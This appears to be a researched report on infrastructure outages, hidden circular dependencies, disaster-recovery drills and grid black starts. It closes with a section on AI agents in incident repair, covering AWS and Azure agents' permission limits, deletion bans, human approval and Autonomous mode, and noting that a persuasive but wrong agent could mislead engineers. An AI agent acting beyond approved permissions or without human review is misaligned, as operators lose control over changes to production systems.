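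The industry was still submitting replies in late August. The Canadian Telecommunications Association (2026) cited Ofcom's view that networks differ and that different technical approaches can work. This is a fair argument against requiring the same design for every management network, especially for small carriers. It is much less convincing for a national carrier's operations centre, where a backup line from another company would be useful whatever equipment the carrier runs.

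## How long can a system run safely without its controls?

Even with a good emergency route, engineers may need hours to find and repair a fault. Users may not notice a fault in the control plane if the system has static stability, meaning that the data plane keeps working on its last known good state while the control plane is unavailable.

AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* uses EC2 as its main example. Each physical server stores all the information it needs to route traffic for the virtual machines it hosts. If the control plane fails, the server stops receiving updates about new machines and new security rules, but existing traffic still flows. That is why virtual machines that were already running kept running during the October 2025 outage, when EC2 had trouble starting new ones for hours.

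### Paying for machines in advance

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are some distance apart and do not share power. A company that spreads its machines across several zones can always run enough of them to withstand the loss of one zone, or it can launch replacements during the outage.

If a service runs in N zones and one fails, the other N − 1 must carry the full load, so each needs enough capacity for 1/(N − 1) of it. Any zone might fail, so all N need that much capacity. The total is N/(N − 1) times the capacity needed for the load, so the spare capacity is 1/(N − 1) of what the load needs.

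| Zones | Capacity of each zone (share of full load) | Spare capacity | Normal use of each zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 75% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% | 83% |

When AWS runs one of its own services in three zones, it keeps each zone at about two-thirds of the load it has tested. Very small services need proportionally more spare capacity than the table suggests, because they can't add a fraction of a machine. AWS's *Best practices for creating highly available workloads* describes a service that needs three machines and has one in each of three zones. To still have three after losing any one zone, it would need five, or 67% extra.

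Launching replacement machines after a zone fails is cheaper than keeping spares running, as AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* acknowledges, but it requires a working control plane and free machines in the surviving zones. Each new machine may also have to download its settings, obtain credentials and register itself before it can do useful work. If every customer in three equal zones relied on this method and one zone failed, the other two would need 50% more capacity than they normally use, and AWS would have to own the spare machines that its customers weren't paying for.

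Suppose a service needs 60 machines across three zones, at $2,000 a year each. Thirty spares cost $60,000 a year. Without them, losing a zone leaves 40 machines doing the work of 60, which costs the company $200,000 an hour until replacements start. Suppose a zone fails once every five years. If replacements always started within ten minutes, the average loss would be less than $7,000 a year, and the spares would cost more than they saved. If the system that launches replacements were down for six hours each time, the average loss would be $240,000 a year. The spares pay for themselves if the launch system has a six-hour outage in more than about 23% of zone failures.

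That rate is far higher than any launch system's ordinary downtime, so spares are justified only if the launch system tends to fail when a zone does. There is good reason to expect this, because losing a zone sends many customers to the launch system at once. Still, a company that would lose only a few thousand dollars an hour in an outage can reasonably risk going without spares.

### Recovering without changing anything

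AWS's *Static stability* says the most reliable ways to recover are those that need the fewest changes, and it advises customers to keep control planes out of the recovery path. For example, a load balancer can send requests only to machines that pass its health checks, and a database can have a second copy running in another zone, ready to take over. In a short video, AWS compares the approach to setting several alarm clocks, because if one fails, the others still ring without anyone having to act.

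Spare machines help only if traffic avoids the broken zone, and a load balancer's tests miss some software bugs. If one of three zones has such a bug, a request that passes through two services, each using all three zones, has a 44% chance (2/3 × 2/3) of avoiding the bad zone. With five services, the chance falls to 13%. If each service calls only machines in its own zone, the chance stays at 67% however many services there are, and engineers can avoid the bad zone entirely by directing new requests to the other zones. For EC2, AWS also installs new software in different zones on different days, so that a faulty release does not break the spare capacity too.

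### The same work in good times and bad

After an outage, a control plane must work through a backlog that can overload it, as happened to EC2's lease manager in October 2025. The AWS engineer Colm MacCárthaigh developed a pattern called constant work, which avoids such surges by making the system do the same amount of work whatever happens. His paper on it, reprinted in All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023), presents it as a way to build simpler and more robust systems, and AWS's *Reliability Pillar* recommends it.

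Suppose a control plane sends customers' settings to a thousand servers, and customers make five changes a second. If it sends each change separately, a three-hour outage leaves 54,000 changes waiting. In a constant-work design, it puts all the settings in one file, and every server loads the whole file every ten seconds, even if nothing has changed. After the same outage, each server loads one file of the usual size and is up to date.

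The design makes servers do a lot of unnecessary loading on quiet days. It would also spread a faulty file to every server within ten seconds unless the company released files in stages. A corrected file would spread just as fast if the servers still worked well enough to load it. Many of the Windows machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed could not load a corrected file.

Static stability keeps a system running in its last state when the control plane stops sending instructions, but it also preserves that state if it is bad. For example, DynamoDB's empty DNS record stayed empty until engineers repaired it by hand.

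### Protection that runs out

Some systems can run without their controls for only a limited time. Google's network kept its routes for several minutes in 2019, but the full repair took over four hours. OpenAI's DNS caches lasted about 20 minutes in 2024, and the first cluster took 80 minutes to recover after engineers found the cause. This grace period prevents an outage only if it lasts longer than it takes to notice and repair the fault.

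A much longer buffer failed in New York on 17 September 1991, at 33 Thomas Street, a tower that housed AT&T's long-distance equipment. The weather was hot, and the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, asked AT&T to run the building on its own generators for the day. Tech Monitor reported that AT&T had agreed to such requests in return for a lower tariff. *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control* (Horn, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, drawing on AT&T's statements and an investigation by the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

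At 10:10 AM a supervisor switched the building to its diesel generators. The telephone equipment ran on direct current, so rectifiers had to convert the generators' alternating current. A voltage spike during the switch tripped a badly adjusted safety relay, which shut off the rectifiers on the 20th floor. Batteries wired to the same supply took over instantly. The voltage dropped slightly, then held steady, and every line kept working.

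The day after the outage, the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reported AT&T's first explanation, that a faulty rectifier had stopped the generators from starting. Horn's version is more plausible because a rectifier converts a generator's output and has no part in starting it.

The batteries could power the lines for about six and a half hours. That should have been plenty of time to reset a relay, but several warnings failed:

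- A warning lamp had burned out.
- An alarm circuit on the 14th floor lacked a 25-inch metal strap. Nobody had checked that alarm since June 1990, and AT&T was due to replace it the following month.
- A clamp on the alarm bell made it ring too quietly for anyone to hear.
- The technicians who normally watched the switch to generator power were away at a class on a new alarm system, according to their union, as Stars and Stripes (1991) reported.

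Anyone who walked into the 20th-floor power room would have seen an alarm, but nobody went in until the evening shift. Staff did not learn that they were on batteries until 4:30 PM, when they tried to switch back to the mains. The batteries ran out about ten minutes later.

Air traffic controllers at the region's radar centre and at Kennedy, LaGuardia and Newark airports lost their radar feeds, main radios and computer links at once. They guided planes with short-range backup radios and relayed messages from tower to tower. The outage cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights and inconvenienced 85,000 passengers, and AT&T took more than seven hours to restore full service, according to *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

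All the main and backup landlines that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, used for the New York area ran through equipment that drew power from the same 20th-floor room. A contributor to *WEATHER*, a NANOG mailing-list thread, recalled years later that the FAA had wanted to buy lines from several carriers but the government's purchasing agency had refused. No official account here confirms that, and lines from different carriers can still run through the same building.

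The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future* reported that AT&T told the FCC the failure became a problem because staff had not followed existing procedures. This is partly fair, since someone should have tested the alarms, but the lamp, the strap and the bell would not have warned even a full team on the 14th floor. AT&T promised to test the alarms at its most critical offices, replace its older power plants and work with the FAA on more backups.

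The FAA lost a backup line again in September 2026, this time while knowingly relying on it. On a Sunday, it moved traffic for a Philadelphia control facility onto a backup fibre line because the main circuit was producing errors. The next day, a contractor accidentally cut the backup in New Jersey, disrupting thousands of flights (Shepardson, 2026, *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup*). Until the cut, controllers would have had normal service but less protection than usual.

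### Why a good buffer delays the repair

Without batteries, AT&T's lines would have failed at 10:10 AM, and the supervisor who had just thrown the switch would have had a good idea why. The batteries kept the service running for six and a half hours but hid the fault for nearly all of that time. Longer-lasting batteries would not have helped much unless someone had noticed the fault sooner.

The remedy is an alarm that goes off when the control plane or the power source fails, even if the service still works. At 33 Thomas Street, that meant measuring the current from the rectifiers, because the batteries kept the voltage almost normal. In a computer network, each server can measure the time since its last contact with the control plane. If an alarm had monitored OpenAI's control planes directly, the caches would have hidden much less of the failure.

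The alarm must also reveal its own failures. AT&T's alarm wire carried current only during a fault, so a broken wire looked the same as a healthy power supply. If the wire had carried current all the time and triggered the alarm when the current stopped, staff would have discovered the missing strap immediately. Constant work has the same advantage. A server that normally receives a file every ten seconds can raise an alarm after a minute without one. If it received only changes, it could not distinguish a failed control plane from a period without changes.

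An alarm helps only if staff believe it. *Loss of Monitoring or Control Capability due to Power Supply Failure* (2019), from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's power grid, reviews seven failures at grid operators. In one, a breaker tripped without anyone noticing and the batteries ran down over two hours. Building staff assumed the resulting alarm was false and did not tell the control room, where analysis relied on outdated data for 90 minutes. In another, maintenance staff told the dispatcher that the batteries would last up to eight hours, but they lasted two. NERC recommends audible alarms that operators must acknowledge, monthly generator tests and accurate records of battery capacity.

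False alarms are a problem because a lost control plane often comes back before any user notices, and engineers woken for nothing soon stop hurrying. It would help if alerts showed how much longer the system can run safely. An engineer can leave a fault until morning if the system can run for three more days and the repair takes an hour, but not if it can run for only 20 minutes.

### What goes out of date

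While the control plane is down, the data plane keeps using its existing settings even when circumstances change. If a customer blocks an attacker's address during an EC2 control plane failure, the servers may not receive the new rule. If a company cancels a dismissed employee's login, servers that rely on stored permissions may keep accepting it for hours.

Routes also go out of date as links break. Suppose a network has 1,000 links, each of which breaks about once a year. The chance that at least one breaks is 11% in an hour and about 94% in a day. If the network cannot update its routes, it may keep sending traffic into a broken link, so it is fairly safe for an hour but probably not for a day.

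Engineers can limit these risks by making stored data expire, but the service then stops when the data expires. Under a stricter rule, Facebook's DNS servers withdrew from the network as soon as they lost contact with the data centres, and in 2021 this took all of them offline.

How long a system can safely use stored data depends on the harm that data can do once it is outdated. An outdated address usually causes a failed request, so it can remain in use for days, but an outdated permission may let in a thief. During an outage, a bank could accept stored permissions for showing a balance but require a fresh check before a large transfer, so most customers would still have a partly working service.

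## Can these dependencies be found before an outage?

Engineers can look for hidden dependencies by mapping which systems use which, starting one service with everything around it removed, or deliberately breaking a running system. Tests and drills have revealed dependencies missing from the maps, although companies rarely publish how many.

### Finding a loop on a map

A dependency map is a graph with an arrow from each system to everything it needs. Engineers can build one from configuration files, which list the services a program is set up to use, or from observed traffic. Meta has used traffic to map the services behind the most important things people do in its apps. According to *Untangling Dependencies @ Scale*, from Meta's @Scale conference series, each user request carries an identifier, which services pass on with any further requests they make. Engineers can then match records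 by identifier to find every service that helped answer the user.

A program can find a loop in such a graph by elimination. It crosses out every system that needs nothing, then repeatedly crosses out any system whose needs have all been crossed out. If it crosses out everything, there is no loop, and the systems can safely be started in the order they were crossed out. If some systems remain, the program picks one and follows arrows to other remaining systems until it returns to one it has already visited. The path between the two visits is a loop. This takes very little time, even with thousands of systems.

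At the company that sells appointment software to dentists, every service depends on the cluster, and repairing the cluster requires the login service, so the program can't cross out anything. Starting from the chat server, the program follows the dependencies to the cluster, then to the login service, then back to the cluster.

A search of the dependency map finds the loop only if the map has an arrow from the cluster to the login service. A map built from ordinary traffic would leave out that arrow, because only an engineer repairing the cluster contacts the login service.

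Dependencies used only at start-up are also easy to miss. Suppose a service runs as 50 copies, each of which restarts once a month and fetches its settings from another server when it does. That makes 600 fetches a year. If the tracing system records one request in 1,000, a year of records has only a 45% chance of including even one of these fetches. A map that begins with users' requests would omit them, since no user triggers them. Caches hide other dependencies, because a service with a stored answer does not need to contact the server that supplied it.

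Maps can also include loops that do not matter for recovery. For example, two services may exchange data all day and still be able to start without each other. An engineer with a list of several hundred loops would have to work out which ones matter.

### Starting a service in a vacuum

Meta built a test system called BellJar to find out what a service needs in order to recover. BellJar supplies virtual machines that look like Meta's real ones, but it blocks all their network traffic, including traffic between programs on the same machine. Only the basic operating system works. The service's engineers then list what they believe it needs, such as DNS or one particular storage cluster, and BellJar makes only those things available.

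A test also contains the commands from the service's recovery runbook and a check that the service is healthy afterwards. If the test passes, the service's engineers know that their runbook works in any outage that leaves the listed systems running, at least on the small scale of the test. They can run the test on every new version before release. Each pass also produces a fresh copy of the runbook, which helps keep the instructions up to date.

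BellJar blocks everything, so engineers don't have to guess what to block, and a dependency nobody has thought of makes the test fail. If they instead removed one service at a time in a company with 2,000 services, they would need 2,000 tests for each service they examined, and about two million more to try every pair. They would also need a complete list of services, which Meta says may not exist.

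Meta introduces the tests gradually because teams often discover dependencies they didn't know about. A team first recovers its service with all dependencies available, then removes them one at a time until recovery fails. Meta found that Python upgrades and permission checks had tied emergency tools to other services, and that logging libraries could crash the tools for starting containers. Certificates can create an especially awkward loop, because every container needs one from a trusted issuer before it can work, and the issuer's own software may run in a container.

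Each team tests only its own service's direct dependencies, so no single test can reveal a loop that spans several teams' services. Meta combines the lists of dependencies into a recovery graph, which a program can search for loops. Meta found that this graph differs from the one it gets by tracing traffic. It has not published how many loops it found or how many services the tests cover.

Meta already had BellJar when its checks missed a circular dependency between its scheduler and a data store the scheduler needed, which stopped the scheduler in one data centre. Meta's (2026) claim that BellJar and a kit for restarting the scheduler have "put the specter of circular dependencies to rest" is therefore too strong. The tests may have missed the loop because the fault lay in which scheduler managed that store, and a test of the scheduler that assumed a healthy store would still succeed.

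BellJar was more useful in the repair. Its recovery kit supplied the tool that let engineers run a temporary scheduler. Lopreiato and colleagues say that Meta afterwards put the store under a different scheduler and required regular drills with these tools, since major outages are too rare to give engineers much practice.

GitHub tests for a narrower problem, which is that some scripts need github.com to install software on its servers. A script may download a tool from GitHub directly or call another internal service that does. Each team used to check its own scripts, and often found such a dependency only during an incident. Blocking github.com on the servers would have revealed these dependencies, but the same servers were handling customers' requests.

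GitHub runs each script in a separate group of processes and filters only that group's network traffic. The script's DNS queries go to a program that checks them against a list of forbidden names. When the program blocks a query, it records the command responsible so that the team knows what to fix. GitHub has used the system since completing a six-month rollout, but does not say how many dependencies it has found.

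A list of forbidden names is weaker than BellJar's approach because somebody has to think of each name. It may also miss downloads by other services. If a script calls an internal service on another machine, that service is outside the filtered group and can still reach GitHub, so the script works in the test but fails in the outage. GitHub keeps a list of every name each script contacts, so an engineer could spot the call there. The company acknowledges that some loops can still get through.

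### Cutting the power to a region

Isolation tests start one service on a few machines, so they can't show what happens when everything starts at once. This is one reason Meta runs storm drills. In the newest kind, Meta makes no preparations before cutting power to a whole region, a group of data centre buildings that share power and network connections. Engineers wait about as long as they would typically need to respond to a real incident, then stop the company's global systems from sending work to the region.

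A region is 50 to 60 times the size of the part that Meta normally expects to lose at once, and restarting one means starting millions of services that must be able to connect to one another. Meta first tested regions that were not yet in use and copies of real ones. It then cut power to its newest and smallest working regions, and finally to large ones that held important storage and AI workloads. It accepted brief errors and some failed equipment, but not lost data, permanent damage to buildings or lasting problems in other regions.

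This work revealed a problem Meta calls a "boomerang". When a region loses power, the control plane sends services signals to shut down. These signals also shut down parts of the control plane, so some services never received theirs. Engineers made the control plane ignore signals about power loss instead of keeping a list of services that should not get them, because such lists go out of date.

Meta's drills have mostly covered storage and databases, and the company is still working towards cutting power to regions that are serving users. It has not said how long a region takes to restart.

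Google also breaks its own systems deliberately. Its *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies on it. The test revealed such dependencies, but it also caused a real outage. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not use important systems. The engineers stopped the test, but their attempt to undo the change failed because they had never tried the undo procedure in a test environment. They restored access within an hour by another method.

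Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues report in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* that Netflix and similar companies regularly inject faults into live systems. An injected fault might make one service slow or unavailable, but only for a small share of requests, which limits the harm. But there are too many possible combinations of faults to test them all. With 100 services, there are 166,750 combinations of one, two or three that could fail. At ten experiments a day, testing each combination once would take about 46 years, and the services would have changed long before then.

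### How to start a power grid from nothing

Electricity companies have planned for complete restarts much longer than software companies have. Most power stations need electricity for pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. Black-start generators can start without an outside supply. Many are hydroelectric, because opening a gate to let water through a turbine takes little power, which a battery or a small diesel engine can provide.

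The generator first supplies a small area, called an island. Its operators add other power stations and customers in small steps, because supply has to match demand at every moment. If a generator can produce 100 megawatts and is supplying 40, reconnecting a town that needs 80 would probably shut the island down again. After a long power cut, the town may also need more than usual, because refrigerators and heaters that normally run at different times all switch on together, like the simultaneous requests in a retry storm. Once the islands are big and stable enough, operators connect them to one another.

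On 28 April 2025, a rapid rise in voltage made generators in Spain disconnect one after another, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years. Spain's plan was to build islands around its hydroelectric plants and its connections to France and Morocco. These are the main steps of the recovery, as ENTSO-E (2025) and a June 2025 report by the Spanish government record them:

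| Time in Spain | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose all power |
| 12:44 | Power arrives from France |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | Operators reconnect the first Spanish customers |
| 14:46 | All of Spain's nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
| 15:14 | The first fuel-burning or nuclear unit joins the grid |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants start |
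| 17:49–19:53 | Spain's main islands join together |
| 18:36 | Spain begins sending power to Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand has power |

Help from neighbouring countries worked best. France was supplying power 11 minutes after the collapse, and the three main grid islands in Spain all relied on France or Morocco. The Moroccan connection was later lost for a time, and operators had to restart the southern island.

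Black start worked less well. Several Spanish plants that were required to start without outside power could not do so reliably, and joined the restoration only after power reached them from elsewhere. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final investigation, lists failed attempts in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, among other places. Portugal's two black-start plants both failed at first, and the faster one took more than three and a half hours to start. The trade publication Enlit identifies them as a gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro and a hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode.

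It is hard to learn much from the individual failures. The Spanish committee asked 67 companies and other bodies for permission to publish their data, and only one gave it. The public version of the committee's report leaves out most of the names.

Communications were another weak point. Grid operators need to talk to power stations and repair crews, but telephone networks need electricity, so the grid and the telephone network can each delay the other's recovery. Power Magazine reports that voice systems failed at power stations and at the companies that run local grids, although the national operators' systems kept working. Some local companies also had to send people to their substations because they could not operate them remotely, even after power returned. The Spanish government says both problems slowed the recovery but does not estimate by how much.

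The investigators recommended that grid operators and important power stations have voice and data links that can work for at least 24 hours without the grid or the public telephone network. That would have covered this blackout, which lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. They also recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, and Digital Substation adds that plants should repeat them after significant changes to their control or protection equipment. Three years is a long gap, because starting equipment that develops a hidden fault about once in ten years would still be broken about 14% of the time.

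Spain and Portugal nevertheless recovered faster than many might have expected. Recovery may be harder for companies whose whole network fails at once, because they have no working neighbour to help them, as Spain had in France. When Meta cuts power to one region, its other regions keep working and can help, but they could not do so when Facebook's backbone failed in 2021.

### The drill nobody runs

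Drills test the failures that somebody has thought of and is willing to cause. Before 2021, Facebook had taken whole regions offline in drills, but never its backbone. Atlassian had practised restoring one customer and restoring all of them, but not several hundred at once. These gaps are easy to see only in hindsight, because both companies had planned for failures of other sizes.

Engineers can foresee some failures that are too dangerous to rehearse. No grid operator would black out a country to test its plan for restoring power, and Amazon had not fully restarted S3's main subsystems in its larger regions for many years before an outage forced it to. If a system is divided into small units, as Amazon planned for S3's index, engineers can rehearse restarting one unit, but that test won't show what happens when all the units start together and compete for the same login service.

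A drill that causes an occasional outage can still be worthwhile. Suppose a yearly drill has a 2% chance of causing a three-hour outage, or about four minutes of downtime a year on average. If the drills find a loop that would otherwise add five hours to an outage once in twenty years, they prevent an average of 15 minutes of downtime a year. But this comparison includes only downtime, and a drill that damages data can cause harm that lasts long after service returns.

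### Workday's backup site writes to live data

A disaster recovery test may have caused the outage on 13 November 2026 at Workday, whose software companies use for payroll, timekeeping and other staff matters. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) reports that the outage began when the test touched production data, the data customers were using. Lorin Hochstein, who had earlier worked on fault injection at Netflix, writes in *Incidents in the news* (2026) that services at the recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the production databases and left the data inconsistent. Five days after the outage, he looked for a public report from Workday and found only other organisations' accounts of what Workday had told them.

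Phillips (2026) reported that evening, in *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts*, that the outage had locked out employees at some 11,500 businesses. That figure may be Workday's total number of customers, since probably no one had counted the affected ones by then.

Nobody has publicly explained how the recovery site wrote to the live databases. A recovery site holds copies of a company's programs and data, ready to take over if the main site fails. One possibility is that the test started programs that still had the live databases' addresses and passwords. Both sites might then have processed the same timesheet, or the recovery site might have replaced a new record with an older one. Even after stopping the test, a company still has to find the wrong records among the right ones, and its backups may contain some of the wrong ones too.

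A recovery site's programs need to write live data when the site takes over from the main one, but they should not be able to do so during a test. The company can give them separate test passwords that work only on copies of the databases, and block network traffic to the real ones. BellJar blocks traffic by default, letting a service under test reach only the production systems its engineers have listed. A company that blocks the traffic also has to test unblocking it, or its recovery site may be unable to take over in a real disaster.

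## What changes when AI agents do the repairs?

When an alarm goes off, an AI agent can now read the logs and the list of recent changes, propose a cause, write a fix and sometimes apply it. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that these agents help smaller teams find root causes and patch their systems faster. They can read far more data than a tired engineer can. But an agent also needs a server to run on, login access and a network, so an outage can stop it too.

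### What the agents may do

AWS's agent, which its documents call either DevOps Agent or Ops Agent, compares measurements, code and deployment records. AWS says the agent can trace faults to causes such as system changes, resource limits and failed dependencies. AWS earlier advised customers to grant it read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026 the agent gained the ability to make changes. Takayama (2026) tested this ability within days and described the test in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*.

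AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, the standard set of permissions for such changes, covers almost everything except the services that manage accounts and identities. Takayama found this rather broad, but the agent never holds all of these permissions at once. A person must approve every change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials for that one operation. Even after approval, the agent won't delete servers, databases or stored files, alter the boundaries that limit permissions, or start a virtual machine that has permissions of its own.

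Takayama tested the agent on two staged faults. Fixing the first required a new firewall rule, which the agent proposed but could not apply because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported operations. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval and added it, and the application recovered.

AWS's ban on deletions should stop its agent from repeating a mistake like Atlassian's in April 2022. Requiring approval might not be enough on its own, since Atlassian's engineers had reviewed the script that deleted the sites. But some repairs require removing something. OpenAI's engineers ended their December 2024 outage by removing a monitoring program, and under a rule like AWS's, a person with separate access to the system might have to do that.

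Microsoft's equivalent for its Azure cloud is Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can run any command that an engineer could type into Azure's command-line tool, and it needs no approval for read-only commands. In October 2025, Microsoft said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval.

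Microsoft's *Run modes* describes when an AI agent needs approval to act. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous mode. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and post to Teams without approval.

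Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then let it act alone on the kinds they have consistently approved. That seems sensible for routine faults, but a company that averages one major outage a year has about a 93% chance of seeing none during a four-week trial. Rogers made a similar mistake when it relied on the success of an upgrade's earlier phases.

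### Seven links in one repair

A shop whose website runs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could set up a largely automatic repair process that AWS describes. An alarm starts DevOps Agent, which finds the cause and writes a plan. Kiro, AWS's coding agent, then changes the shop's code and submits the change for review. The only step that needs a person is approving the change, after which the deployment system installs it.

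Each link in such a chain has its own way of failing in a large outage:

| Link | What the repair needs from it | How the outage could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A signal to start | CloudWatch could not process most measurements for over 12 hours in 2020 |
| Agent platform | Somewhere for the agent to run | It may run in the region that failed |
| Model provider | Answers from the AI model | All of one provider's main models returned errors at once in November 2026 |
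| Cloud region | Logs and code to read | GitLab's measurements had gaps in 2025 because it kept them in Google's storage |
| Login service | Credentials for the agent | It may depend on the database or DNS that failed |
| Approval | A person who can reach the button | Many customers could not log in to AWS's console in December 2021 |
| Production system | A control plane that accepts the change | OpenAI's control planes were too overloaded to do so in 2024 |

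If each of the seven links is down 0.1% of the time for unrelated reasons, at least one is down about 0.7% of the time, which hardly matters. If a large outage instead gave each link an independent 10% chance of being broken, the chance that all seven worked would be only 48%. Real links tend to fail together, so the true chance would be somewhat higher, but when the chain did break, several links would often be down at once.

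An AI agent needs an alert, a login and a working control plane, just as an engineer does. It also depends on the agent platform and the model provider, but these added dependencies do no harm as long as the engineer can make the repair without the agent. An agent at the dentists' appointment company might have worked out within a minute that the cluster was out of storage, but it would have been stuck at the same login page as the engineer.

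If a repair needs human approval and the login for approving it has failed, nobody can release the fix even when it is ready. Autonomous mode removes the approval step, but it also removes the human check, and the agent may still have to wait for a person. In either mode, when Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission, it asks a person for temporary access through Entra, Microsoft's login service. An agent left to work alone overnight may therefore spend the night waiting for a reply.

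Where these tools run also matters. AWS also offers a review of code changes before release, which it says checks, among other things, whether a change will break a system's alarms. This could prevent some outages. AWS's *It passed every check and still broke production* describes the review as a preview in the Northern Virginia region, where several of AWS's worst outages began. A company that required the review for every release would need a way to skip it, because an outage in that region could otherwise delay an emergency fix.

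One option is to run the agent on a different cloud. Microsoft says its agent can gather evidence from a customer's systems on AWS and Google Cloud, so a company whose site runs on AWS could keep its agent outside the failing provider. The agent would still need AWS to grant it access.

### When the model provider is down

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had two disruptions on 13 November 2026. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, and platform.claude.com* (2026) records login problems from 09:58 UTC that affected the chatbot and Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The notice does not list the API, the interface that other companies' programs use to access the model. An automated repair agent using the API might therefore have kept working while an engineer was unable to log in to Claude Code.

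The second disruption did reach the API. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (2026) reports degraded performance from 13:09 UTC. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Claude Login and Service Problems on Nov. 13* (2026) notes that Anthropic fixed the login fault. But five days later, Hochstein could find no details of what had gone wrong in either disruption.

Workday and the FAA both had serious outages that same day, so other engineers may well have wanted Claude's help with repairs and not got it. Neither Anthropic's notices nor Hochstein's round-up of the week's outages mentions a case. That isn't strong evidence that there were none, because an engineer whose agent stops answering opens the logs herself, and a post-mortem is unlikely to record a 20-minute delay.

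An outage in another service can also hamper an AI agent. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists, among Anthropic's other recent incidents, errors in Claude's connector to Microsoft 365 on 12 November, the day Microsoft's long outage began. Pingoru gives no cause, though the timing suggests the Microsoft outage. A company that kept its runbooks in Microsoft 365 might have had a working model that could not open them.

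Ten days later Claude had another fault, this time across its whole range of models. *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026) quotes Anthropic's notices, which list five models, from the small Haiku to the large Fable and Mythos, and "other Claude models". Anthropic identified the cause within eight minutes and deployed a fix ten minutes later, but IsAIDownNow recorded 78 minutes before service looked normal. A repair agent that switched to a smaller Claude model would have run into the same errors.

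Partial failures of this kind disrupt agents more than they disrupt people who ask one question at a time. An investigation might take 50 calls to the model, one after another. If 20% of calls fail and the agent tries each one up to four times, it has a 92% chance of completing all 50. If 60% fail, the chance is about 0.1%. The retries also add load to the provider while it is trying to recover.

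Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI now handle some troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do. If an AI company needed such an agent to repair the service that runs the agent's own model, it would have a circular dependency, because an outage of that service would also disable the agent. The company could avoid this by running the agent on a separate copy of the model, much as GitHub keeps a separate copy of its own code.

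### How good are they at it?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the company's own coding agents between 1 August and 18 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when they wrote code to run finished models and serve them to users.

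These tasks were not outages. An agent monitoring a training run normally has all its measurements, but in an outage half of them may be missing. The 25% is still less discouraging than it looks, because the study of incidents at Microsoft Teams found that most repairs need no new code. The figures will also soon be out of date. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, although OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

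An agent doesn't have to be right every time to save time. Say an engineer needs 60 minutes to find a cause by herself. The agent offers one after five minutes, and she needs ten more to check it. If it is right, she has the cause in 15 minutes. If it is wrong, she starts from scratch and takes 75. With a 79% success rate the average is:

0.79 × 15 + 0.21 × 75 ≈ 28 minutes.

The agent breaks even when it is right 25% of the time, and below that she would be better off ignoring it.

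This assumes she can recognise a wrong answer in ten minutes. During the 2020 Kinesis failure, AWS's engineers took almost two hours to find that their leading theory was wrong. A convincing argument from an agent for that theory could have led them to restart thousands of servers twice.

Agents should save the most time in outages where people have the data but can't make sense of it. Roblox's engineers spent about 50 hours on Consul before they suspected the right feature, and an agent could have compared every recent change with the slowdown while they swapped hardware. An agent would probably have helped less at Rogers, because nobody could reach the error logs for part of that outage, and an agent couldn't have either.

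### Microsoft's one-hour target

Microsoft has good reason to plan for AI agents to help with diagnosis. During the November outage, no engineer could have read the responders' 11,000 messages and also done her job. An agent could have read them all, kept a single list of theories, and marked the ones responders had already ruled out.

Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said in the company's internal memos that the failed component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", Reuters reports. He probably meant that one outage had used up ten years of allowed downtime. A service that aims to be up about 99.97% of the time may be down for 2.4 hours a year, or 24 hours over ten years. Castro takes the remark to mean that small failures had piled up over a decade. If he is right, it is a further argument for agents, which might have spotted the pattern in advance.

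Faster diagnosis would also leave much of the delay. In a memo from earlier in November, Jason Henderson, who runs the group responsible for these services, wrote that an urgent fix in a separate incident had taken five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's systems worldwide. His target for the most urgent security problems is one hour from detection to safe worldwide deployment. An agent that identified the cause in the first minute would not have shortened that rollout. Microsoft's plans to shed load, partition traffic and recover faster may therefore do more than the agents to meet the one-hour target.

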